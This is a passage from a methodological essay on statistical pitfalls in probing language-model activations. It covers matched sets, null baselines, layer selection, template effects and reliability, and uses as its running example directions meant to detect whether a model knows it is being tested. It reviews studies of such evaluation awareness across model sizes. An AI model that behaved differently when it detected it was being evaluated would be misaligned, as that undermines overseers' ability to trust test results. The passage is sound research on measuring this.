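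The PIQA test is the most informative because the researchers who trained that model had added a random selection of the questions to its training data, either 7 or 50 times. Braun initially got a p-value of 0.0075 on one of the four tests by comparing its result with those from shuffled labels. This comparison treated the placebo's contribution as exact, but across random splits it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled-label results did. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. The low p-value had also come from the model trained on the questions 7 times, although memorisation should produce a stronger signal in the one trained on them 50 times.

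Braun's method avoided a false claim here, but it also failed to detect contamination in a model trained on the questions 50 times. It hasn't yet detected a known case of contamination in a real model, so its null results are weak evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

### Does a non-significant difference mean that the sets match?

A confound can partly separate the two sets even when they don't differ significantly on it, yet researchers often decide in this case that no correction is necessary. Suppose the exam researcher selects 20 exam prompts and 20 chat messages, with average lengths of 100 and 80 tokens and a standard deviation of 40 in each set. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the researcher reports that the sets have the same length. But the means are half a standard deviation apart, so if the lengths are normally distributed, length alone separates the sets with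 an AUROC of about 0.64.

The p-value depends too much on the number of prompts to measure how well the sets match. With 200 prompts in each set and the same averages, it would be far below 0.001, although length would be exactly as good a predictor as before. With 10,000 prompts in each set, even a gap of 5 tokens would be highly significant, although the AUROC from length would be only about 0.54.

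Sassenhagen and Alday also point out that such a test concerns the wider populations from which the prompts came, whereas the confound depends on the particular prompts in the experiment, whose lengths the researcher already knows. The mistake was common in the journal they surveyed, *Brain & Language*. Of 86 articles that reported known properties of their stimuli or participants, 58 included significance tests on them, and 47 of those treated a non-significant result as evidence of a match.

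They recommend matching the sets as well as possible and reporting the means, standard deviations and standardised difference (0.5 in the example above). The researcher should then include the confound in the main analysis and collect enough data to estimate its effect. For probes, it also helps to report the AUROC from the confound alone and to plot both distributions, because two sets can have the same average length but different spreads.

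How much a remaining difference between the sets matters depends on how strongly it affects the score. If the score on the "being tested" direction rises by 1.2 points per hundred tokens, a 20-token difference in length accounts for 0.24 points. That would hardly matter if the sets' scores differed by 5 points, but it would explain most of a 0.3-point difference.

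## Would the same analysis find a signal where there is none?

Suppose the exam researcher has matched the two sets closely and the probe still has an AUROC of 0.65. To judge this score, the researcher needs to know what the same analysis would give if there were no signal. That score could be well above 0.5, because a flexible classifier can learn accidental patterns and a researcher who tries many layers will tend to report the one that scored highest by chance.

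The usual approach is to remove the signal, rerun the analysis and look at the score. There are at least four ways to remove the signal, and they test different things.

| Null | What the researcher changes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns "exam" and "chat" to the prompts at random | Whether chance and overfitting could produce the score |
| Control task | Gives each word (or question) one random label wherever it occurs | How well the probe could do by memorising arbitrary labels |
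| Random directions | Replaces the direction with random vectors | Whether almost any direction would separate the sets |
| Untrained model | Resets the model's weights to random values | Whether the score depends on what the model learned |

None of these nulls rules out a confound by itself. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with lettered options as well as with being tested, so the baseline drops to about 0.5. A probe that detects only the lettered options would easily score higher.

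### Shuffled labels and random directions

To get a p-value from shuffled labels, the researcher repeats the analysis with $B$ different shuffles and counts how many of them, $k$, score at least as high as the real labels. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so the p-value can never be zero. With 20 shuffles, it can't go below 1/21, or 0.048. It takes that value whenever the real labels beat all 20 shuffles, whether by 0.01 or by 0.3. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the test is valid for any number of shuffles, but that a small number limits its resolution and power.

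Random directions are often a very easy null to beat. In the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-14B's activations, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{5120}$, or 0.014. Suppose the two sets of prompts are five standard deviations apart along one direction, and prompts within each set vary equally in every direction. Along a typical random direction, the sets would be only 0.07 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.52, and any direction that tracked length would do better.

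Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a few very large entries can dominate every projection. Random directions may then all rank the prompts in nearly the same order, or its reverse. Their average AUROC will still be close to 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The researcher should report how far the AUROCs of random directions typically fall from 0.5, not just their average. A stricter null recomputes the difference of means from shuffled labels, since the resulting directions tend to lie where the activations vary most.

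### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks. It studied probes that read the activation at each word and predict the word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Such a probe could do well just by memorising each word's usual part of speech.

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary is given one of 45 tags at random. If "garden" gets the tag for a past-tense verb, it keeps that tag in every sentence of the training and test data. These tags contain no grammatical information, so a probe can only predict them by identifying the word and recalling its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The results below, in percent, are for the first layer of ELMo,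 an older language model.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and by 21.6 points on the random task. Its small advantage on tagging may therefore come from its greater capacity rather than from grammar that a linear probe can't find.

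Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from easier access to the identity of each word.

The exam researcher could give each exam question a random label that all its rewordings share. If a probe predicts these labels well on held-out prompts, it is identifying individual questions, which means rewordings of the same question are in both the training and the test data.

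### Is a more powerful probe worse evidence?

Hewitt and Liang ask whether a high score means that the activations encode linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. If a probe can predict the tags from the activations, then the activations contain information about the tags, however complicated the probe is. They measure this as the mutual information between the tag $T$ and the activation $R$, which satisfies

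$$I(T;R)\;\ge\;H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's expected log loss. A weaker probe has a higher loss, so it underestimates the information by more. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best-performing probe available, even if it is complex.

A control function can replace the control task. It reduces each activation to the identity of its word, so that one can estimate how much more information the full activation contains. For parts of speech, BERT's activations beat this control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between pairs of words, they beat it in all eleven, but with at most 12% more information.

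This objection matters most for claims that information is present. A probe's capacity is then no reason to discount its score on new data, and the researcher should compare that score with a baseline such as word identity. But that is a weak claim, since activations may retain nearly everything in the text. Claims about internal signals usually mean that a property is easy to read, often along a single direction. For those claims, it matters whether a simple probe is enough and whether the same probe could learn arbitrary labels just as well. Pimentel and colleagues themselves call for a more formal definition of ease of extraction.

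*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) demonstrates another weakness of selectivity. If only the probe could learn the random labels, as control tasks assume, control accuracy shouldn't depend on which model supplies the activations. Li and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a copy whose weights were reset to random values. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which learns a sequence of vectors that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag. The figures are percentages.

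| Method | Part of speech, trained | Control task, trained | Part of speech, untrained | Control task, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Control accuracy was much lower on the untrained model for all three methods, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. The methods also rank differently under the two nulls. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8 points, but on the untrained model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), while the two probes do far better. Li and colleagues take the untrained-model result as evidence that prompting learns little by itself. A low selectivity score may therefore mean only that a method is good at reading word identity from a trained model.

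### Shuffling labels only among similar items

Restricted shuffling can test for a confound because it permutes the labels only among items that are alike in length, frequency or position. Suppose 80 of 100 exam prompts and 20 of 100 chat messages are long, and the rest are short. A score that depends only on length has an AUROC of 0.80. Shuffling all the labels lowers this to about 0.5. Shuffling them separately among the long items and among the short ones leaves it at 0.80, because each group keeps its number of exam labels. A probe that scores 0.80 is therefore far above the full-shuffle baseline but no better than the restricted-shuffle baseline.

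If every long prompt were an exam prompt and every short one a chat message, shuffling labels within length groups would leave every label unchanged, so every shuffle would give exactly the original score. The restricted null can't separate aliased explanations either, but the identical scores make the problem obvious.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used restricted shuffling to study how a model's output weights change during training. In Pythia-160M, each token has a row of weights that converts the final activation into a score for that token. The researchers trained probes to predict from a row whether its token belonged to a category, such as animals, for 35 categories from the lexical database WordNet. A probe could succeed by detecting that a token is common, for example, so they shuffled the labels only among tokens similar in frequency, length, row size, spacing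 and type of characters. In another null, they replaced each category with random tokens that matched it on the same properties.

By training step 1,000, all 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both nulls. Each null used only 20 draws per category, so no single category could have a p-value below 0.048. We would expect one or two of the 35 to beat all 20 draws by chance, so this result is strong evidence for the categories as a group. A Bonferroni correction for 35 tests requires a p-value of at most 0.05/35, so establishing a signal in any one category would have required at least 699 draws.

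At least one of those categories passed for the wrong reason. Variants of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", are separate tokens, so a random split can put near-duplicates on both sides. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side, accuracy for nouns describing relations fell to 0.500, which is chance. The restricted shuffle did not reveal this problem because it moved each token's label separately. Variants that shared a label in the real data often had different labels after shuffling, so recognising them no longer helped the probe. A null should preserve such groups, for instance by shuffling labels between whole words. At the end of training, keeping variants together lowered the median accuracy across all categories only from 0.874 to 0.841, so most of the result remained.

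### Does a probe only detect the position of an activation?

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) applied the same idea to position. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out their reasoning on questions from 25 tasks. They then inserted activations from this reasoning, one at a time, into a run where they prompted the model to answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted these labels on held-out questions with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

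Activations from early in the reasoning are labeled as recovering more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance just by detecting position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the share of recovering labels at each position, and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. They also ran a control task that gave each position one random label.

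| Average AUROC | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |

The control task shows that the probes can decode some information about position. But probes that could use only the success rate at each position scored close to chance, so those rates explain little of the original scores.

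The real labels beat the within-position shuffle for all 50 probes, but one of these, for Qwen on causal judgement questions, scored only 0.524, so beating the shuffle doesn't show that a probe is useful. The shuffle also mixes labels between different questions. If activations from easy questions are labelled as recovering more often at every position, a probe could score well by recognising easy questions, and it would still beat the shuffle, which removes that advantage. Computing the AUROC within each question would test whether the probe can distinguish recovering from failed activations in the same piece of reasoning.

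### The cost of choosing the best layer

Suppose the exam researcher computes a direction from one group of prompts and uses it to score 100 new exam prompts and 100 new chat messages. If the direction has nothing to do with the label and the prompts are independent, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1n_2}}=\sqrt{\frac{201}{120{,}000}}\approx0.041$$

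where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of prompts in the two sets. At one layer chosen in advance, an AUROC of 0.58 would be just about significant. But researchers often test every layer and report the best. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B might amount to only ten or so independent attempts. The table shows what happens if the researcher picks the layer whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.

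| Independent layers | Typical distance of the best layer from 0.5 | Chance that at least one layer looks significant | AUROC needed for an overall error rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 5% | 0.580 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 40% | 0.615 |
| 40 | 0.098 | 87% | 0.632 |

If a direction carries no signal, the expected AUROC for the best of ten independent layers is 0.575. An AUROC of 0.60 would easily pass the single-layer test but wouldn't be significant after accounting for the choice of layer. Layer selection alone can't plausibly explain the scores above 0.7 that Heidari and colleagues reported for their best layers, also with 100 prompts in each set.

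It is hard to know how many independent attempts the layers represent. The researcher can avoid this problem by including the choice of best layer in the null distribution. For each shuffle, the researcher relabels the prompts once, reruns the analysis at every layer with those labels, and keeps the best score. Using the same labels at every layer preserves the correlation between layers. The p-value comes from comparing the real best score with the best scores from the shuffles.

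Picking the best layer with the real labels and then shuffling labels only at that layer is a mistake, because it compares the best of many real scores with shuffled scores from a single layer. The same applies to choosing the token position, the pooling method or the probe's penalty after seeing the scores. Trying four pooling methods at each of ten layers makes 40 attempts, and if both the layers and the pooling methods are independent, the bottom row of the table applies.

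The alternative is to fix the layer in advance or choose it using separate prompts. Reporting the other layers also helps. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave results for three late layers of each model, and the layers they used for their main results were within 0.003 AUROC of the best of the three, so choosing among those layers made almost no difference.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

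*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. It cites studies in which several methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The methods include probes, circuit discovery (which looks for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour) and saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report the same for sparse autoencoders, using Pythia models of many sizes and several ways of randomising the weights. In many settings, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones, and the features from both received similar scores from automatic explanation methods.

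In the simplest of its own experiments, the *Dead Salmons* paper correlates the main directions of variation in an untrained BERT's activations with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05, but the paper predicts that they would disappear after a correction for multiple testing, as the apparent signal in the salmon did.

Sentiment probes trained on 1,000 sentences clearly beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT. But the difference between them and probes on 100 randomly reset copies of BERT wasn't significant at any layer. By the formula for the p-value, at least five of the 100 untrained copies must have matched or beaten the trained model at each layer. Part-of-speech probes did significantly better on the trained model than on the untrained copies only at the middle layers.

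An untrained network can score this well because random weights preserve a lot of information about the input. Even with random embeddings, a mean-pooled reading is close to a bag of words, and later layers scramble this information but may not erase it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly warns that the layers that fail to beat the null in its own results don't necessarily lack information about parts of speech.

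He and colleagues had Pythia-6.9B read short stories in which one person gives something to another, and trained a probe to predict whether the recipient was the first or second person named. The probe was 92.8% accurate even before the model had any training. For comparison, they also trained probes on random numbers in an array of the same shape as the activations. These probes stayed near chance on another task, predicting whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Unlike random numbers, an untrained network's activations contain information about the prompt.

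If a probe does no better on a trained model than on untrained copies, its score isn't evidence that the model learned to represent the property. The activations may still contain the information, and the model may still have learned the property in a form the probe can't read. If the probe does better on the trained model, training has made something easier to read, but that could be a confound such as topic or layout. A trained model probably represents both better than an untrained one, so the exam researcher's probe could easily pass this test without detecting anything about being tested.

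*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests nulls that take less compute for large models, such as resetting a single block or rotating the activations at random. Random rotation is useless for the linear probes in this example. With the usual penalty on the size of a probe's weights, the learned weights rotate with the activations and the predictions stay exactly the same. Every random draw would therefore tie with the real result, and the p-value would be 1 however strong the signal was.

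According to the paper, better nulls are only a first step, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same results equally well. A null can show that chance or an untrained network doesn't account for a score, but it can't show which of the remaining explanations is correct.

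## Does the result hold for prompts that were not tested?

A permutation test keeps the prompts fixed. It can show that a direction separates these 100 exam prompts from these 100 chat messages better than chance, but researchers usually want to make claims about exam prompts in general.

### The chosen words are a sample

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for a similar leap, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball, Chen and Herley explain it in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) with a thought experiment that Clark borrowed from an earlier paper.

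Suppose people type nouns exactly as quickly as verbs. One experimenter picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs at random, and the nouns happen to be easier. Another picks 40 different words, and this time the verbs happen to be easier. If each tests enough people, both will get significant results that contradict each other. Each result holds for the words tested but not for nouns and verbs in general. Testing more people doesn't help, because the analysis treats the words as fixed, as if any other words would have given the same result.

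In a probing study, the templates and framings correspond to the words, and the items placed inside them correspond to the people. Ball and colleagues showed how much a template can matter by asking GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in random lists of 15 words. The model was right in 61.2% of 500 trials when the question came before the list, with a margin of error of about 4 points, and in 88.6% when the question came after it. The margin of error covers only the random choice of lists, so it doesn't account for the 27-point change that another template could produce.

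Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that language materials usually have to be a sample, because the number of possible sentences is unlimited. Yet *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) found that researchers in social and cognitive psychology seldom allow for this in their analysis. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that ignoring it can, in extreme cases, raise the false positive rate to at least ten times the intended one.

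Some researchers think the problem is smaller in careful experiments. Schuurman (2011) summarises an argument by Raaijmakers that experimenters don't always choose words at random, and that good matching removes much of the variation that causes false positives. Matching does make it less likely that the chosen nouns happen to be easier than the chosen verbs, but it can't show that another matched set would give the same result. Framings are also particularly hard to match because their wording creates the condition.

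### Letting the effect vary between templates

Suppose the exam researcher writes five templates, each with an exam version and a chat version, and puts the same 100 questions into all of them. The templates and questions are then crossed, meaning that every question appears in every template. A model of the direction score $y$ for question $i$ in template $t$ is

$$y=\beta_0+T_t+I_i+(\beta_1+S_t+R_i)\,x+e$$

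Here $x$ is 1 for the exam version and 0 for the chat version, and $e$ is random noise. The researcher wants to know $\beta_1$, the average effect of the exam version over all templates and questions that could have been in the study. $T_t$ and $I_i$ are random intercepts, which raise or lower both versions equally. $S_t$ and $R_i$ are random slopes, which make the effect itself larger or smaller for a particular template or question.

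Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, warn that many researchers include the intercepts and leave out the slopes. The intercepts cancel when the researcher subtracts the chat version from the exam version, but the slopes don't. With $k$ templates and $n$ questions, the squared standard error of the estimated effect is

$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{kn}$$

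where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the corresponding term. If the effect has a standard deviation of 1 point between templates, five templates give a standard error of at least 0.45 points, however many questions the researcher adds. A model without random slopes omits the first two terms, so with enough questions almost any average difference will look significant.

Barr and colleagues recommend including every random slope that the design allows. In their simulations, doing so reduced statistical power only slightly, even when the true slopes didn't vary. Random slopes don't make five templates enough, though, because five values give only a rough estimate of how much the effect varies between templates.

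### How much are 1,000 items worth?

A quick way to see the problem is to ask how many independent items the data are equivalent to. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variation between items that comes from differences between templates. For $k$ templates with $m$ items each, the effective number of items is

$$N_{eff}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.2 for the exam-minus-chat differences.

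| Templates | Items per template | Total items | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |

With ten templates, going from 1,000 to 10,000 items adds the equivalent of two independent items. Spreading the original 1,000 items over more templates helps far more. Treating the 1,000 items in the top row as independent makes the standard error 4.6 times too small, so an effect that seems to be four standard errors from zero is less than one standard error away.

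The same applies to repeated answers to one prompt. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) collected 50 answers to each of eight main questions, and uses the prompt as the unit of analysis because the 400 answers come from only eight prompts. Treating each answer as the unit would be what Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls pseudoreplication. Lin suggests averaging the results within each cluster (here, the answers to one prompt), fitting a multilevel model like the one above, or using a cluster bootstrap.

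In a cluster bootstrap, the researcher draws ten templates at random from the original ten, with replacement, and keeps all the items from each template drawn. Some templates may appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recomputes the result, repeats this several thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval. Resampling individual items would keep the same ten templates in nearly every draw, so the interval would leave out the variation between templates.

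In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs of situations that differ in one fact relevant to safety, and measured how much this fact changed a model's judgement or action. They computed their main intervals by resampling pairs. Because many pairs share a template, they also resampled 43 families of templates and repeated the analysis with each family left out in turn, which is a good way to check whether a single template produces most of an effect.

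The cluster bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. With five templates, a typical 95% bootstrap interval for an average extends about 1.75 standard errors to either side, whereas a $t$-interval extends 2.78. Lin advises against relying on the bootstrap to correct for having few clusters, and notes that no single cutoff separates safe numbers of clusters from unsafe ones.

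A sign-flip test makes the limits of a small sample more obvious. The researcher computes one exam-minus-chat difference per template. If the average effect is zero and templates are equally likely to deviate in either direction, each difference was just as likely to have the opposite sign. The p-value is the share of all possible sign patterns that give an average difference at least as far from zero as the observed one.

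Five templates have $2^5=32$ sign patterns. Even if all five differences are positive, the pattern with all five negative is just as far from zero, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625. This test therefore can't be significant at the 5% level, however many items there are and however large the effect is. A sixth template lowers the minimum to 0.031. A $t$-test on the five differences could give a smaller p-value, but only by assuming they are normally distributed, which is almost impossible to check with five values.

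With many prompts, the test can detect an effect that is fairly inconsistent across them. In one of Nadaf's comparisons, the difference was positive for only 69% of 75 prompts, yet the p-value was about 0.0001, the lowest possible with 10,000 random flips.

### Correcting for many layers or features

Testing every layer makes the number of templates even more important. A Bonferroni correction for 40 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.00125, which a sign-flip test can't reach with fewer than 11 templates. A more efficient test flips each template's sign at all layers together and keeps the best layer from each flip, as with shuffled labels, so six templates could be enough.

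For separate hypotheses, Lin recommends choosing a few main tests in advance and applying the Holm correction to them. Holm's method compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For a larger exploratory set, Lin suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The usual method finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,r/m$, and counts the $r$ smallest as significant.

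Suppose the exam researcher tests 1,000 sparse autoencoder features on ten templates. The lowest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.00195, so about two features should have the same sign in all ten templates by chance. Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, so no feature can pass. With false discovery rate control, if 40 features have the same sign in all ten templates, all 40 pass, because their threshold is $0.05\times40/1{,}000$, or 0.002. If only 30 do, the threshold is 0.0015 and none pass, although most of the 30 are probably real. The false discovery rate guarantee also depends on how the tests are related, and features scored on the same ten templates are unlikely to be independent.

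### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Noël applied this reasoning to studies of whether larger models are more aware of being tested. For each model, these studies build a direction from prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary deployment, then score how well it separates a different set of test items. Noël writes that Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that the score rises with model size, while Manek (2026) reported that it falls.

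Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings and combined them into 36 pairs, with the same task text inside each. Every pair gives a direction for each model. Each direction is tested on 400 items labelled testing or deployment from a public dataset on situational awareness, and its score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Since the distance has no sign, a reversed ranking counts as much as a correct one.

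The main experiment used four sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows the scores for one evaluation framing, which describes a trial monitored by an oversight team, paired with three deployment framings. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
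| A model behind an app's API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. A researcher could therefore report that awareness rises with size, falls with size or doesn't change, just by describing deployment differently.

Correlations from four points are so noisy that they must exceed 0.95 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so neither +0.94 nor −0.82 would count as a trend by itself. All six evaluation framings gave both positive and negative correlations, but Noël calculates that pure noise would do this 83% of the time. To test whether the slopes were more than noise, Noël split the test items into random halves and computed each pair's slope on both. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which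 corresponds to a reliability of 0.874 for the full set of items.

This shows that a pair of framings produces a stable trend in these four models, but both halves of the split used the same models, so it doesn't show that the pair would produce a similar trend in others. The best evidence on other models comes from Noël's repetitions with Qwen3 and OLMo-2, where some correlations were again positive and others negative.

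Noël's framings might also be more varied than those researchers normally write, in which case the range would exaggerate the problem. Noël replies that both published correlations fall within that range, although the researchers who reported them chose their prompts independently. That is a fair answer to the charge that the framings are absurd, but the 36 pairs are a designed set, so their spread doesn't estimate the spread in published work.

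The directions also differed between pairs of framings. Two directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees, while two from the same pair but different items had a cosine of 0.9995. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variation in the directions to a component that all the pairs share, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing.

The shared component is the most plausible place to look for a general signal of being tested, but it could also reflect shared wording. For example, all three deployment framings in the table contain a statement that no one is grading or reviewing the model, so part of the shared component might come from negation.

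### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Noël measured the influence of the framings with generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for test scores that depend on the choice of examiner, questions or occasion. The method estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each of these choices and from their interactions. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance.

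Some of the remaining variance does no harm to a comparison. If one framing raises every model's score by 0.05, the ranking stays the same. The damage comes from interactions, in which a framing raises one model's score and lowers another's. The reliability of a ranking based on $k$ pairs of framings and $n$ blocks of items is

$$E\rho^2(k,n)=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{mf}^2}{k}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n}+\dfrac{\sigma_{res}^2}{kn}}$$

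Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{mf}^2$ and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ are the variances from the interactions of models with framings and with items, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ is the remaining variance. A value of 1 means the ranking would be the same with any other framings and items. Researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.80.

Noël estimates a reliability of 0.018 for one pair of framings and one block of items. Noël's figures imply that the variance from the interaction between models and framings is about 46 times the variance between models, and that the variance from the interaction between models and items is about 3.4 times as large. Adding items reduces only the item interaction, so reliability can't exceed 0.021 with one pair of framings. Adding framings raises that limit to 0.541 with the four item blocks in Noël's design.

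The 36 pairs reuse the same six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, so they are not independent either. Counting the pairs as independent framings is the same kind of mistake as counting items instead of templates, and it would have raised the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

By these estimates, no number of framings would give a reliability of 0.80 for the four Qwen2.5 models. About nine pairs would be enough if the models differed as much as their published scores suggest, but Noël found that the published spread of 0.102 between them fell to 0.023 after averaging over the 36 pairs.

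The reliability is therefore low partly because the four Qwen2.5 models differ so little on this score. The 0.018 means that a single pair of framings can't rank them. The score might still rank models that differ more, as the results for OLMo-2 suggest.

| Model series | Sizes tested | Range of correlations | Share that are positive | Variance from the model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
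| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The reliability for Qwen2.5 is 0.012 here because Noël recomputed it with the convention used for the other series. In all three series, the interaction between model and framing was larger than the variance between models. But most correlations in each series were positive, so the data are compatible with a weak tendency for the score to rise with model size.

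The exact percentages deserve little weight. The main design has four models, which leaves three degrees of freedom for the variance between them, and Noël gives no intervals for the variance components. Such intervals can be wide. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of safety scores from five models at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Noël's figures also varied greatly with the choice of models. Adding a fourth family, SmolLM2, raised the estimated reliability of comparisons between families from 0.00002 to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher figure because all the SmolLM2 models are small, so a difference in size looks like a difference between families.

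Prompts don't always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three prompt styles and reports that they contributed little variance, even including their interactions with the choice of model. But that study measures the items the models assess, not the models themselves, so it addresses a different comparison. For claims about models, *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) divides the interaction between model and instrument by the sum of that interaction and the model's own component. A ratio near 1 means the score describes a particular combination of model and instrument. The equivalent ratio for Noël's Qwen2.5 results is about 0.98.

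### What does a meaningless direction score?

Adding more framings doesn't fix a test set whose two classes differ in obvious ways. In the 400 items that these studies use, the testing items are artificial multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and the deployment items are requests from real users. Noël trained a classifier on counts of 725 words and got an AUROC of 0.993, with repeated texts kept in the same fold. Length alone gave 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" predicted testing, while "write" and "message" predicted deployment.

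This shows that a direction could score well by responding to almost anything that distinguishes multiple-choice questions from chat, as in the 2×2 study of prompt format. It doesn't show that word counts are better than the probe, because the classifier was trained on labelled items from this set, while the directions came from separate prompts without using those labels.

Noël used the 204 pairs of prompts that Manek released to test how well a meaningless direction would do. The published direction is the average difference between the two prompts in a pair. Noël reversed a random selection of these differences before averaging them, which removes their consistent meaning but keeps the prompts, the layers and the choice of the best layer. Noël repeated this 200 times for each of four Qwen2.5 models and for two prompt formats from Manek's code.

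The average score of these meaningless directions, the null floor, was between 70% and 116% of the published score. It is this high partly because the two classes differ in so many ways that many directions pick up some difference, and partly because the score comes from the best layer. One of the four models scored at least two standard deviations above its floor with one prompt format, and two of the others did with the other format, so no model did with both. The 7B model's published score of 0.190 was below its floors for both formats, 0.220 and 0.203.

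A score close to the floor means that this direction, on these items, gives little evidence that the model represents being tested. The model may still have such a representation. The problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. When Noël added directions for refusal, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded their floor by two standard deviations.

Noël also reanalysed the two conflicting studies, with different outcomes. The correlation of +0.600 that Chaudhary and colleagues found across 15 models fell only to +0.561 after Noël subtracted the score that choosing the best layer would produce by chance. This chance score made up about 30% of the typical score, but subtracting it had little effect on the correlation because it hardly changed with model size.

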